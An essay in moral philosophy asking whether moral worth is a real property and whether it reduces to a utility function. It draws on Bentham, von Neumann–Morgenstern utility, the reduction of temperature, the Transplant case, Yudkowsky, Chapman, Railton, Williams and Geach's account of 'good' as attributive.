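# Is moral worth a real property, and can ethics be reduced to a utility function?

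## What "moral worth", "utility function" and "reduction" mean

Moral worth is how much a being, an act or an outcome counts morally. People often speak of it as if it came in amounts, as when they say that one person's life counts as much as another's, that cruelty is worse than rudeness, or that a famine is a greater evil than a power cut. Jeremy Bentham, who gave utilitarianism its classic form in the late eighteenth century, wanted to make such comparisons exact by adding up pleasures and pains. Economists and decision theorists later developed the utility function, which assigns numbers to options or outcomes and gives higher numbers to the preferred or better ones. A moral utility function is one meant to measure how morally good outcomes are. Some philosophers think that ethics could in principle consist of finding the right one and acting on it.

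Others think this is a mistake, but they disagree about what the mistake is. Some doubt that worth is a property of anything. Some accept that it is a property but deny that it has a scale, and some object that defining worth as pleasure or satisfied preference replaces it with something else. The debate is hard to follow, partly because its central words each have several meanings. For example, an economist and a moral philosopher can both say "utility" and mean unrelated things.

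### Worth and goodness

The worth of an outcome is how good or bad the outcome is. The worth of a being is its moral status. According to *The Grounds of Moral Status* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an entity has moral status if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. A neighbour's dog has moral status if some reason not to hurt it concerns the dog itself, and not only the neighbour's feelings or property.

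A difference in how much two beings stand to lose is easily mistaken for a difference in status. Suppose there is much stronger reason to save a woman from death than to save a rabbit. She may have the higher status, or she may simply lose far more by dying. In the second case, according to the same entry, she and the rabbit could have the same status.

For utilitarians, having moral status means having one's interests counted in the sum that determines which action is best. Their opponents hold that a being with status gives everyone else reasons that come before any such sum and may conflict with it, such as the reason not to kill one person to save several. If the opponents are right, someone could correctly rank every outcome by total welfare and still not know how to treat a person.

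Immanuel Kant used "moral worth" more narrowly, to mean the credit an act earns from its motive. In *Moral Worth*, Nomy Arpaly distinguishes this general kind of credit from the desirability of the act. Her example is two people who give equally to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other purely because her accountant urged it. The gifts are equally desirable, but the givers do not deserve equal praise. The dispute about utility functions would remain even if everyone agreed on who deserves credit for what.

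"Good" also has several uses, and *Value Theory* (2008) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of each main one. Something is good simpliciter if it is good without qualification, as in "It is good that you came". Something is good for someone if it serves that person's welfare, as in "It is good for him to talk to her". Something is good of its kind if it is good as a thing of that kind, as in "That is a good knife".

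A moral utility function is supposed to track goodness simpliciter, or what is good, full stop. Many utilitarians calculate this by adding up what is good for each individual. The entry raises a difficulty for this approach. We also say that an outfit will not be good for your tan line, but nobody wants to add the good of tan lines to the total. Utilitarians who do this must therefore first say whose good counts, which is a question about the standing of beings that they can't answer by adding.

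### How "utility" changed its meaning

Bentham started from the ordinary meaning of "utility", which is usefulness. His *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) defines utility as "that property in any object, whereby it tends to produce benefit, advantage, pleasure" or happiness, or to prevent their opposites. Utility in this sense belongs to things such as blankets and laws. A blanket's utility is its tendency to produce the pleasure of being warm, not the pleasure itself.

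That distinction did not last. John Broome's *'Utility'* (1999) recounts how the economist W. S. Jevons adopted Bentham's definition in the 1870s and how its meaning then shifted among his successors, from an object's tendency to produce good to the good it produces. A person's utility came to mean her own good, or how well off she is. Economists and philosophers still use the word this way.

Around 1900 the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto gave utility a different role. He took preference as basic and, according to Ivan Moscati's *Ordinal Utility*, treated utility as a numerical index of preferences. Suppose Ann prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 describe her preferences, and so do 100, 2 and 1. This kind of utility is called ordinal because only the order of the numbers matters, so it makes no sense to ask how much more utility Ann gets from tea than from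 coffee.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave "utility" another meaning in 1944, when they brought in risk. They proved that if a person's preferences among gambles obey certain axioms, one can assign numbers to outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' numbers weighted by their probabilities. If a function u describes her choices in this way, the only others that do have the form au + b, with a positive, just as one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit by changing the zero and the size of the degree. The numbers therefore give more than a ranking, and it makes sense to say that the step from water to coffee is twice the step from coffee to tea. But they describe her choices under risk and are not defined in terms of pleasure or welfare. According to the Institute for New Economic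 Thinking's *What's in a Name?*, Morgenstern saw that the word "utility" suggested a link to earlier economics that did not exist, but he could not find a better word.

People make mistakes when they establish a claim about utility in one of these meanings and then rely on it in another. The simplest mistake is to treat preference as welfare. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger may prefer the outcome in which she donates. That outcome then has higher utility for her by definition, but it does not follow that the operation is good for her.

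A utility function that represents someone's preferences about risk need not measure her good. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome imagines that the goodness of a person's day is just the number of hours she spends thinking about philosophy. She must choose between one hour for certain and an even chance of two hours or none. Both options average one hour, so if her utility measured her good, she would have to be indifferent. Quite plausibly, she prefers the certain hour. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory allows this, because her utility need not equal her hours. If it is the square root of the hours, the certain hour has a utility of 1 and the gamble has an expected utility of half of √2, or about 0.71, so she maximises expected utility by choosing the certain hour.

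Kenneth Arrow warned in 1951 that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gave the new utility scale no special ethical significance, and that treating it as if it did would leave the distribution of income "governed by the tastes of individuals for gambling". John Harsanyi, who used the theorem to defend utilitarianism, disagreed. He wrote in 1975 that a von Neumann–Morgenstern function does more than record a person's attitude to risk. He argued that it also indicates how much importance she attaches to things, because "as its name shows, it is a utility function". Broome thinks Harsanyi mistook a technical term for ordinary English. That seems right about the passage, but it does not settle the matter, because Broome also thinks Harsanyi's work contained a much better argument for the same conclusion.

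Confusing the two senses of "utility" does most damage when people add utilities together. Economists often write the value of a state of affairs as W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, where each u is one person's utility. If the u's measure how well off people are, this is the utilitarian formula. If they only describe preferences, the sum means very little. Suppose Ann wants a quiet evening and her flatmate Bob wants a party. Ann's numbers are 2 for quiet and 1 for the party, and Bob's are 1 and 3, so the party wins by 4 to 3. Multiplying Ann's numbers by ten changes nothing about her preferences, whether over evenings or over gambles, but quiet now wins by 21 to 13. Something other than preference has to set the size of each person's unit, and someone who thinks the word "utility" has already set it won't look for what does.

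### Reduction, identity, elimination and reification

To reduce one thing to another is to show that it is nothing over and above the other. The usual example is the heat in a gas. Once physicists have described how the molecules move, they don't need to add heat as a further ingredient. The phrase "over and above" comes from the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, and *Scientific Reduction* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with an influential early description of the idea. Reduction has a direction, since the molecules are more basic than the heat. It should also bring understanding, as when someone who knows how molecules move can work out why a sealed can bursts in a fire.

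Identity means being the same thing, as the morning star and the evening star are both the planet Venus. It has no direction, so neither star is more basic than the other. Many reductions rest on identities, but learning that two names refer to the same thing may not explain anything about it.

Elimination means dropping something from our picture of the world because it turned out not to exist. For example, when doctors came to explain certain afflictions as disorders of the brain, they stopped believing in demons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that philosophers sometimes use "reduction" to mean identification and sometimes to mean elimination. This is unfortunate, because a reduction in the usual sense keeps the thing it reduces. Heat is still real even though it is molecular motion.

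Reification is treating an abstraction, or a way of speaking, as if it were a thing or a quantity in the world. For example, if the average household has 2.4 people, it would be reification to think that some actual household has 2.4 people in it. Bentham was aware of this danger, and called the community a "fictitious body" whose interest is only the sum of its members' interests. Critics of utilitarianism can ask whether that sum is any less fictitious, since nobody feels the total pleasure.

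A true comparison does not prove that there is a quantity behind it, though comparisons make it especially easy to assume one. One person is taller than another because she has more height, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on value theory, it is not very plausible that one can opener is better than another because it has more "can-opener value". The example does not show that moral worth is a fiction, since worth might be a quantity like height.

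### Three claims that people run together

Philosophers have a set of names for views about whether moral claims describe anything:

- **Moral realism** is the view that some moral claims are true, and true independently of what anyone thinks of them. (Not every realist insists on the independence, as *Moral Realism* (2005) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.)
- **Naturalism** is the realist view that moral properties are natural properties, of the kind that the sciences and ordinary observation study.
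- **Non-naturalism** is the realist view that moral properties are not natural ones, though Michael Ridge (2025), in *Moral Non-Naturalism*, suspects that philosophers disagree as much about where to draw this line as about which side is right.
- **Error theory** is the view that moral claims try to state facts and fail, because there are no such facts; the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) compares it to atheism about talk of God.
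- **Expressivism** is the view that moral sentences voice attitudes and do not report facts, so that "Murder is wrong" is closer to "Murder? Yuck!", an example from *What is Metaethics?*, an introductory post on the forum LessWrong.

These names help to pull apart three claims about worth:

1. The reality claim: moral worth is a real property.
2. The scale claim: moral worth has a single scale that numbers can measure.
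3. The reduction claim: moral worth is nothing over and above something non-moral.

Bentham can be read as holding all three claims. He thought that "ought", "right" and "wrong" have meaning only when interpreted by the principle of utility, and he measured the interest of a community by a sum. Anyone who learns the subject from him learns the claims together, but it is possible to accept one without the others.

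G. E. Moore accepted the reality claim and denied the reduction claim. In a 1903 passage quoted in Against Professional Philosophy's *G. E. Moore's Open Question Argument Against the Naturalistic Fallacy* (2022), he wrote that whoever thinks of "intrinsic worth" has a unique property before his mind, and that this property cannot be defined. Someone who denies the reduction can still rank outcomes on a scale. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, ranked them by total happiness but held that the basic notion of ethics, what one ought to do, could not be defined in non-moral terms.

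A value pluralist, who thinks that there are several basic values, may accept the reality claim and deny the scale claim. Suppose pleasure and knowledge are both good in themselves, and one outcome has more pleasure while another has more knowledge. The pluralist can say that both outcomes really have worth, but that neither is better and they are not equal. She could instead believe in a fixed rate of exchange between pleasure and knowledge, which would make the outcomes comparable. Someone who recognises only one value can also deny the scale claim. On one reading of John Stuart Mill, only happiness is good in itself, but it comes in higher and lower pleasures, and there is sometimes no fact about whether a little more of the higher makes a person happier than a lot more of the lower. A naturalist who identified worth with this kind of happiness would accept the reduction claim but not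 the scale claim.

Someone can even deny that worth is real and keep something like the scale. R. M. Hare thought moral sentences were a kind of prescription, closer to commands than to reports, and he was still a utilitarian. Someone with his views can't treat the numbers as measuring a property of outcomes, but can still use them to rank every outcome and say which to bring about.

Nobody can consistently accept the reduction claim and deny the reality claim if the thing worth reduces to is real. If worth is nothing over and above pleasure, and pleasure exists, then worth exists. Someone who says that worth is only pleasure and concludes that there is no such thing as worth is eliminating worth rather than reducing it, and needs an argument that worth doesn't exist, like the arguments against the existence of demons.

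## The charge that the reduction explains nothing

Those who reduce moral worth to utility say they have explained worth as physicists explained heat. Some critics reply that they are just talking about something other than worth. The temperature of a gas is a good standard for judging the reduction of worth, because physicists agree on how temperature was reduced and what that achieved.

### Temperature and molecular motion

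Suppose a box of volume V holds N gas molecules of mass m, which fly about and bounce off the walls. The pressure on the walls is the combined force of these impacts. A molecule that moves twice as fast hits a wall twice as hard, and it also crosses the box and returns in half the time, so the pressure depends on the square of the speed. Adding up all the impacts in three dimensions gives

pV = ⅔NE

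where p is the pressure and E is the average kinetic energy of a molecule (the average of ½mv², where v is its speed). Experimenters with thermometers and pressure gauges had already found a law that we now write as pV = NkT, where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is a constant. If both equations hold, then E = (3/2)kT. So the temperature of a thin gas is the average energy of its molecules' motion, in different units.

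The match between the equations is only part of the reason why physicists accept the reduction. It also has four merits that we can look for in other reductions:

1. Physicists can measure the molecules' motion without a thermometer. In 1920 Otto Stern boiled silver atoms off a hot wire, sent them through a slit in a spinning apparatus, and worked out their speed from how far the rotation shifted the mark they left.
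2. The reduction explains why the old concept worked. People used thermometers for more than two centuries before anyone understood them, and they could do so because colliding molecules share out their energy until the thermometer matches its surroundings.
3. It corrects some old beliefs. Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that heat was a weightless fluid, which they called caloric, and there is no such fluid.
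4. It predicts new facts. James Clerk Maxwell calculated in 1860 that, over a wide range of pressures, thin air should slow a moving disc as much as dense air does. He found this hard to believe, but he and his wife Katherine tested it a few years later and it was true.

Ethics isn't physics, so a reduction of worth might fail one of these tests and still be correct. But a reduction that failed all of them would only rename worth, without adding to what we know about it.

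### The same tests for worth

One claim is that the moral worth of an outcome is its total utility. "Utility" here means everyone's pleasure minus everyone's pain, not the numbers that describe a person's choices.

*A Critique of "Utility"*, a March 2025 essay on the blog The Wayward Axolotl, argues that we can't measure utility at all, let alone without already knowing how good the outcome is. It considers five things utility might be: a contribution to reproduction, the strength of a desire, net pleasure, the work someone would do to get a thing, and the money they would pay for it. The case against money is the most concrete. A man takes home $3,000 a month and spends $500 of it on food and $500 on entertainment, so by this measure he values them equally. When his pay falls by $500, he keeps buying the same food and gives up entertainment altogether, which shows that he valued the food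 more all along.

The example is sound, but it only refutes a crude view. Economists usually think that the price of food reflects what the last bit a man buys is worth to him, not everything food is worth to him. The author says that people simply feel pleasure and pain, and that observers can at most infer them from faces and behaviour. That is true of observers, but a patient can tell her dentist, without relying on any moral opinions, that the second injection hurt more than the first. Pleasure therefore passes this test in part, but less well when we compare her pain with someone else's, which a utilitarian has to do before adding anything up.

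The test can also become circular without anyone noticing. Suppose two people disagree about whether a placid gardener had a happier life than an anxious but brilliant surgeon, and they settle it by asking which life was better. They have used worth to measure happiness, so they can't then use happiness to explain worth. Stern would have made the same mistake if he had worked out the speed of his atoms from a thermometer reading and then reported that speed and temperature always agree.

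A utilitarian can offer an explanation of why ordinary moral concepts work. If worth is total happiness, it's no surprise that people think cruelty worse than rudeness, or that every society has some rule against killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism (the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong) cites R. M. Hare for the idea that moral intuitions evolved to lead us to acts that maximise utility, at least in likely circumstances. This would be the right kind of explanation, like that of why thermometers work. But it needs evidence, and the obvious evidence is mixed. Evolution favours whatever helps a creature leave descendants, which often differs from what makes everyone happiest. Most parents feel that they owe far more to their own child than to two strangers' children. We would expect that feeling if intuitions tracked reproduction, but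 it is harder to explain as a guide to total happiness.

Utilitarians disagree about whether their theory should correct old beliefs. The standard case, which the same entry describes, is Transplant. Five patients will each die without a new organ. A sixth person, who is in the hospital for routine tests, is a match for all of them. A doctor could kill him, give his organs to the five, and never be found out. Five lives contain more utility than one, so classical utilitarianism implies that the doctor should kill him. Most people find this abominable.

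Some utilitarians say that most people are wrong, arguing that our intuitions evolved to fit normal situations and that we have no reason to trust them in one this strange. Physicists treat the sense of touch similarly. A metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench on the same winter morning, but physicists say it isn't colder and can explain why it feels that way.

But according to the entry, most utilitarians would rather change the theory. They might say that one killing is worse than five deaths from illness. Critics then change the case so that the five are dying because someone tried to murder them, and doing nothing leads to five killings. A utilitarian can answer that outcomes have different values from different points of view, and that a killing by the doctor is especially bad from hers. Critics then change the case again, so that the doctor herself wounded the five.

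Scientists also adjust their theories to fit the data. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals added two terms to the gas law, for the size of the molecules and their attraction to each other, because real gases did not quite fit the simple version. Later experiments could measure the size of molecules independently. Nobody has an independent way to measure how much worse a killing is than a death. We choose the number that gives the right verdict about Transplant, so it can't explain why that verdict is right.

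Utilitarians who appeal to rules do better. They say an act is wrong if it breaks a rule whose general acceptance would have the best consequences, and they point to facts anyone can check. Doctors allowed to kill patients for their organs would misjudge when it was worthwhile, and people who knew about the rule would stay away from hospitals.

No moral theory predicts the result of an experiment, so we have to adapt the test of new facts. The closest equivalent to a new fact is a verdict that hardly anyone had reached before the theory and that people later came to accept. Bentham reached at least one such verdict. Around 1785 he used the principle of utility to argue that the law should not punish sex between men, which was then a capital crime in England. Many people now agree with him, and that is a success for the theory, though a believer in individual liberty could have reached the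 same verdict. But the theory also implies that the doctor should kill her patient, and people have not come to accept that. To tell which of these verdicts is a discovery and which is a mistake, we need a way to recognise a good verdict independently of the theory.

None of this refutes utilitarianism. Sidgwick ranked outcomes by happiness without reducing "ought" to anything non-moral, so he could treat the link between happiness and goodness as a basic law. A reductionist says that happiness and goodness are the same thing, so she, unlike Sidgwick, must give an explanation like the physicists'.

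### Fake utility functions

In *Fake Utility Functions* (December 2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, described how a moral principle can appear to explain everything without explaining anything. He discusses people who think they have found the one simple goal that would make a superintelligent machine safe. One of them proposes that the machine should maximise complexity. When asked about a mother's love for her children, he replies that the relationship between parent and child is very complicated, so the machine would encourage it.

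Yudkowsky points out that a machine that really wanted complexity would keep looking for something more complex, whether or not humans liked what it found. He also thinks the argument is backwards. Someone who valued only complexity would say that a mother's love matters because it is complex, and that it would matter less if it became simpler. But someone who recommends complexity because it leads to mothers loving their children already values the love, so his conclusion comes from his other values, even though he credits the principle.

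Yudkowsky does not object to utility functions. He says that a utility function can have any number of terms, and that one which captured human values would need a great many. His evidence is that people did not derive a parent's love for a child, or a child's for a parent, from any other value. This seems right about psychology, but it does not show that the things we value have no single source of worth. People can value something before they know or care about what explains its worth, just as they valued hot baths before anyone knew that heat was the motion of molecules.

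His point about the direction of an argument is more useful because we can test it. Suppose Ruth says that only happiness matters. She approves of friendship, learning and honesty because, she says, they make people happy. So far her principle fits every case. Then she is offered a pill that gives lifelong contentment, but anyone who takes it will lie in bed and never again have a friend, learn anything or finish a piece of work. Ruth says she wouldn't take it and wouldn't want her daughter to either.

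Ruth might refuse the pill for a good reason that fits her principle, since people who take it stop working and others then go hungry. But we can stipulate that machines do the work and that the pill is safe, permanent and free. If Ruth now accepts it, her principle is sincere, however odd her choice may seem to the rest of us. If she still refuses, she may say that the pill doesn't give *real* happiness. But when we ask what it lacks, she mentions friends, achievement and knowing the truth about one's life, which are the things that happiness was supposed to explain. She has put them into the meaning of the word, so "only happiness matters" now means little more than that good lives matter.

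Peter Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, draws a similar lesson from Robert Nozick's experience machine, which can give its user any experiences she likes. Most people recoil from the idea, and Railton thinks this is because they care about what they actually do and are, as well as how life seems to them. He also doubts that friendship and knowledge are valuable only as ways of getting happiness. But he still places outcomes on a scale. He suggests a list of basic goods that includes happiness, knowledge, autonomy, solidarity and beauty, and says that the right act is the one that contributes most to their weighted sum. So the pill is an objection to reducing worth to happiness, but not to the claim that outcomes have a scale.

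A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's original post had tried to compress his own morality into as few principles as he could. When the short version disagreed with his actual opinions, he often, though not always, found that his opinions needed to change. For example, a principle of caring about all suffering might lead someone to act on suffering abroad, which he had never thought about before. This suggests a rough test for telling a genuine principle from a fake one: whether it has ever made its owner give up an opinion he wanted to keep.

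### Answering an easier question

Psychologists have studied a similar mistake, which Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick call attribute substitution. Kahneman (2018) explains it in the text of his 2002 Nobel lecture, which draws on their work together. A person who has to judge something difficult instead judges something related that comes to mind more easily, and gives that as her answer. For example, if someone asks her what proportion of long-distance relationships end within a year, she may in effect answer a question about how easily she can think of ones that did.

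Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested this directly with a description of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., who was intelligent, orderly and rather dull, with little sympathy for other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group ranked the same fields by how likely he was to be studying each one. The description made Tom sound like a student in the smaller fields, and the second group had information indicating that it was unreliable, so they should have relied mainly on how many students each field had. Instead, their ranking almost matched the first group's, with a correlation of 0.97.

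People may do the same when they judge worth. Kahneman reports a study in which people answered questions such as how important each of 37 public causes was, how much they would donate to it, and how much moral satisfaction a contribution would give them. The causes ranked very similarly on every question. He argues that people consulted one feeling about each cause and expressed it on whatever scale they were given.

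Utilitarians may be answering an easier question, "How much happiness is there?", in place of "How good is this outcome?" This account helps explain people like Ruth, who don't notice what they are doing. It is less fair to Bentham, who knew which question he was answering and defended his choice at length. According to Kahneman, people who notice a substitution adjust their answer or give it up, and Bentham did neither. The experimenters could also use statistics to work out how someone should have judged Tom W., and so show that the respondents went wrong. Critics of utilitarianism have no such agreed standard. To show that Bentham answered the wrong question, they would first have to show that worth is something other than happiness, which is the point in dispute.

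Attribute substitution gives us a reason to distrust quick answers about worth on the critics' side as well. If people often report a feeling when asked for a judgement of worth, they may be doing so when they recoil from the pill or from the doctor in Transplant.

### Wrong-way reductions

David Chapman makes almost the opposite complaint in *Wrong-way reductions*, a page of his online book *Meaningness*. He uses "reduction" as mathematicians do, for turning one problem into another. A good reduction leads to an easier problem whose solution is most of the solution to the original. For instance, to find the smallest number that both 12 and 18 divide, one can find the largest number that divides both, 6, and then divide 12 × 18 by it to get 36. Chapman notes that most scientific reductions are not of this kind. Physicists reduced temperature to molecular motion to explain it, and they would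 not have minded if tracking the molecules were much harder than reading a thermometer.

A wrong-way reduction replaces a problem with a harder one. Chapman's example is someone who wants to know which team will win a game and sets out to predict exactly how many goals each side will score. If he knew the scores he could compare them, but predicting the winner is much easier. Chapman thinks people make this mistake because they dislike messy problems and are attracted to tidy ones, even those nobody can solve.

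He applies the idea to ethics in *Utilitiarianism is an eternalism* (the spelling is his), where "eternalism" is his word for refusing to accept that meaning and ethics are vague and untidy. He says that a utilitarian would have to do three things:

- predict all the effects of each action;
- give a number to how good or bad each effect is for each person;
- combine these numbers into a meaningful total.

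Chapman says that all three are quite impossible. He thinks utilitarians have swapped the difficult but manageable problem of deciding what to do for a hopeless one. The page is marked as unfinished, and some of it reads like a draft. For example, Chapman writes that utilitarians, when pressed, usually admit that no known version of their theory gives correct answers even in principle, but he names none who has. Those who accept the killing in Transplant plainly think their theory does give correct answers.

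Yudkowsky describes people who find a question too easy, whereas the utilitarians in Chapman's account find theirs too hard. These descriptions can both be accurate, because people use the word "happiness" in different ways at different moments. Ruth never adds anything up, and her idea of happiness is loose enough to yield whatever answer she already favours. If she tried to work out how much pleasure each option would produce for everyone affected, her other values could no longer determine her answer, but she would face Chapman's three tasks. To avoid both problems, a utilitarian has to be strict enough for the theory to rule something out, but not so strict that nobody can apply it.

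Chapman's sports example is less damaging than it looks, because forecasters often predict the winner from how many goals each team is likely to score, without knowing the exact score. If one team averages two goals a game and the other averages one, and goals come at random and independently of each other, the better team wins about 61 per cent of the time, draws about 21 per cent and loses the rest. A utilitarian can likewise weigh an action's likely effects by their probabilities without knowing what will happen.

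Utilitarians aren't the only people who need to predict outcomes. A mayor deciding whether to evacuate a town before a storm needs a forecast, whatever moral theory she holds. Chapman says that a morality of rules merely requires people to follow the rules, but a rule such as "protect the public" doesn't give her that forecast.

### Criterion and decision procedure

Utilitarians have a more general reply to the charge that their theory is unworkable. They distinguish a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for deciding what to do. In *Act-utilitarianism*, R. Eugene Bales (1971) argued that objections from practical difficulty fail because they confuse the two. According to act-utilitarianism, the right act is whichever available act produces the most utility. This could be true even if nobody should ever try to calculate utilities.

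The idea is much older than Bales. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Bentham saying that he did not expect people to go through his calculation before every moral judgement, and finds similar remarks in Mill and Sidgwick. It also compares the utilitarian to a golfer. The laws of physics determine where the ball goes, but a golfer who tried to work out the forces before each shot would play badly. Similarly, total return is what makes an investment good, but an investor may get the best return by buying an index fund and not thinking about returns after that.

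Railton develops the point furthest. He distinguishes *subjective consequentialism*, the view that people should always deliberate by asking which act would do the most good, from *objective consequentialism*, the view that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good. He accepts only the second. In one of his examples, a tennis player is so obsessed with winning that he plays badly, and his coach tells him to think about the game and forget the result. The player comes to love tennis for its own sake, and he wins more. He still wants to win, and would give up the new attitude if it made him play worse.

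Railton's *sophisticated consequentialist* relates to the good as this player relates to winning. Railton imagines a husband, Juan, who looks after his wife because he loves her. Juan doesn't calculate the benefits of each kindness, but he would change how he lives if he came to think he couldn't defend it morally. Railton admits that such a person will sometimes act wrongly by his own standard. Someone who trains himself to help at once in emergencies will occasionally do harm that a moment's thought would have prevented, but over a lifetime he does better than someone who always stops to think.

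Bernard Williams thought consequentialism was in serious trouble if it required stopping people from using it. Railton replies by imagining a demon who punishes humanity horribly whenever people fail to follow Kant's ethics. A consequentialist in that world would have good reason to become a Kantian and even to make everyone forget consequentialism. But the theory would still be true there, since the terrible consequences are the whole reason for abandoning it. A theory can therefore be true even if people should not believe it. Consequentialists who accept this can recommend ordinary ways of making decisions. Brad Hooker explains in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* why they should recommend a procedure made up mostly of rules.

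This reply deals with most of what Chapman says about prediction. If utilitarianism is only a criterion, our inability to foresee every effect of an act shows that we often don't know what is right. That may be uncomfortable, but it is hardly absurd. And sometimes we do have good grounds for a judgment, as in the encyclopedia's example of a man who tortures and kills his children. They might have grown up to be mass murderers, or might equally have cured diseases, but most likely they would have lived normally happy lives. So we have good reason to think that he made things much worse.

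It is harder to see how anyone could use the criterion to pick the best decision procedure, as many utilitarians propose. The investor with the index fund eventually learns her return, but nobody learns the total effect of a policy of keeping promises, because its effects continue indefinitely and mix with those of everything else. At best we can make rough comparisons, such as between a society where people mostly keep their word and one where they don't.

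Chapman's other two tasks are to give each effect a number and to combine the numbers into a total, and here the distinction between criterion and procedure doesn't help. A golf ball has a definite mass and speed whether or not the golfer knows them. If one person's grief and another person's joy also have definite sizes on a common scale, then we are merely ignorant of them, and the criterion can stand. But if they have no common scale, then there is no total, and "the act that produces the most utility" may not pick out any act. The criterion would still work when one option is better for everybody, but it would give no answer in many other cases, including most of the ones people find difficult. So Chapman is right that utilitarians depend on a total they can't calculate, but he hasn't shown that no such total exists.

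### Williams on theory

Williams also thought that moral theories, and utilitarianism above all, rely on too few ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) quotes him as denying that there can be any "very interesting, tidy or self-contained theory of what morality is". He complained that philosophers who claimed to study moral language looked at little beyond "good" and "ought", and said that "there should be attention to more of it". People also describe each other as cowardly, brutal or grateful, and they express much of what they know about ethics in these words.

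Alan Thomas, in *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams* (2024), adds that Williams thought theorists claimed unearned authority over ordinary ethical experience. Williams regarded our ordinary understanding of ethics as a long tradition with many religious and social strands. If he was right about its history, a single idea is unlikely to lie behind all of it.

Williams's best-known example appeared in 1973. Jim, a traveller, comes upon a captain who is about to have twenty captives shot. As a guest's privilege, the captain offers to free the others if Jim shoots one of them himself. A utilitarian finds the choice easy, because one death is better than twenty. Williams thought that Jim probably should shoot, but he objected that the utilitarian reaches this verdict too quickly. It matters to Jim that he himself would be killing a man, and it seems right that it should. A theory that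 only compares outcomes cannot easily account for this.

Having few ideas is no fault in itself. Physicists explain a great deal about heat with very few, which is one reason their reduction is good. But they can also start from moving molecules and recover the variety that the reduction left out, explaining why a metal railing feels colder than a bench, or why sweating cools the skin. A utilitarian can try something similar with Jim. She can say that people who feel a special horror of killing usually do more good than people who don't, so it's a good thing that Jim feels it. That explains why we should want people like Jim, but not why Jim is right to think that the killing would be his, and that this counts for something when he decides. She can reply that it doesn't count for anything, and that he only feels as if it does. But then she is correcting our beliefs about Jim, as some utilitarians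 correct our beliefs about Transplant, and she needs the sort of independent support that physicists have when they tell us that the railing is no colder than the bench.

Critics complained that Williams was mostly negative, and he did not offer a rival theory. He replied that this only looks like a failing to someone who assumes that all serious thought about ethics must take the form of a theory. That is fair. He gives good reasons to think that nobody has yet explained our many ethical ideas by means of one, but he has not shown that it can't be done. Nobody in 1700 had a successful theory of heat either, and physicists later explained it as the motion of molecules.

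### Value as a substance

The Wayward Axolotl's essay also argues that people find the idea of utility natural because they picture value as a substance. We ask how much value something has, as if it contained value the way a bottle contains milk, and we talk of companies "producing" value and customers "consuming" it. Since we can measure a substance and add up amounts of it, we assume we can do the same with value. The author objects that value works more like a car's accelerator pedal than its speedometer, because our desires make us act but don't measure anything outside our heads. The author concludes that utility is a "convenient fiction", helpful in game theory but misleading to anyone who takes it literally.

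One reader replied that voltage, inertia and entropy aren't substances either, but properties of systems, and that nobody calls them fictions. Voltage is a difference between two points, not some stuff inside a battery, so a single point has a voltage only relative to another. So even if value is not a substance, the essay's author can't conclude that it is not a real quantity. Similarly, physicists gave up caloric, the supposed substance of heat, but kept temperature.

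The comparison with voltage removes an objection, but it doesn't give us a reason to believe that moral worth is real. Engineers believe in voltage because they can measure it in several independent ways and use it to predict what a circuit will do. Someone who thinks moral worth is the same sort of quantity still has to say how it can be measured.

She also has to say what sort of quantity worth is, because not every real quantity adds up. If we pour together two buckets of water at 40°C, the energy in them adds up, but the temperature stays at 40°C. Utilitarians need the worth of different people's lives to add up as energy does, but worth could be perfectly real and still not add up, like temperature.

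## What the grammar of "good" shows

Asking whether worth adds up like energy or averages out like temperature makes sense only if outcomes have some goodness. The British philosopher Peter Geach thought they do not. His argument is about the word "good" and does not depend on any premise about pleasure or what anyone can measure.

### Red cars and good cars

In *Good and Evil* (1956), Geach sorted adjectives into two logical types. He called "red" predicative because "this is a red car" splits into "this is red" and "this is a car", which two people could find out separately. One might see a distant red shape while her colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car. He called "big" attributive because "this is a big flea" does not split into "this is big" and "this is a flea". If it did, a big flea would be a big animal, since a flea is an animal.

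Geach claimed that "good" is always attributive, so two friends can't discover that something is a good car by one learning that it is good and the other that it is a car. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson later turned this into a general test of whether an adjective carries over from one kind of thing to another. "Red" does, since a red car that is also a birthday present is a red birthday present. But if Frank is a good burglar and also a parent, it doesn't follow that he is a good parent.

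Geach concluded that "there is no such thing as being just good or bad". Whatever is good is a good something, such as a good knife or a good man. If we say "Frank is good", our listeners have to supply a noun, usually "man", though among thieves it might be "burglar".

He did not think this made goodness a matter of taste. He compared "good" with "the square of". There is no single number by which we can multiply every number to get its square, but each number still has exactly one square. Similarly, the features that make a knife good differ from those that make a stomach good, but someone who knows what knives are for can find out whether a particular knife is good.

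Some nouns don't supply a standard, however, and Geach thought "event" was one of them. His example is Caesar's murder. Dying is bad for any living creature, but this death suited Caesar if he wanted people to worship him as a god, and his killers may have acted well or badly. Geach thought it senseless to ask whether the murder was a good or bad event.

Geach's argument matters to consequentialists because they tell us to bring about the best outcome, and "outcome" seems to give us no more of a standard for goodness than "event" does. If Geach is right, the numbers in a moral utility function don't measure anything.

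Their opponents would welcome this conclusion. People who think the doctor in Transplant must not kill her patient usually admit that five survivors would be a better outcome than one, and then have to explain why the doctor may not bring about the better outcome. Philippa Foot, who also doubted that outcomes are good or bad in this sense, remarked that utilitarianism haunts even those who don't believe it. If Geach was right, neither outcome is better in this sense, so opponents of utilitarianism don't have to admit that one is.

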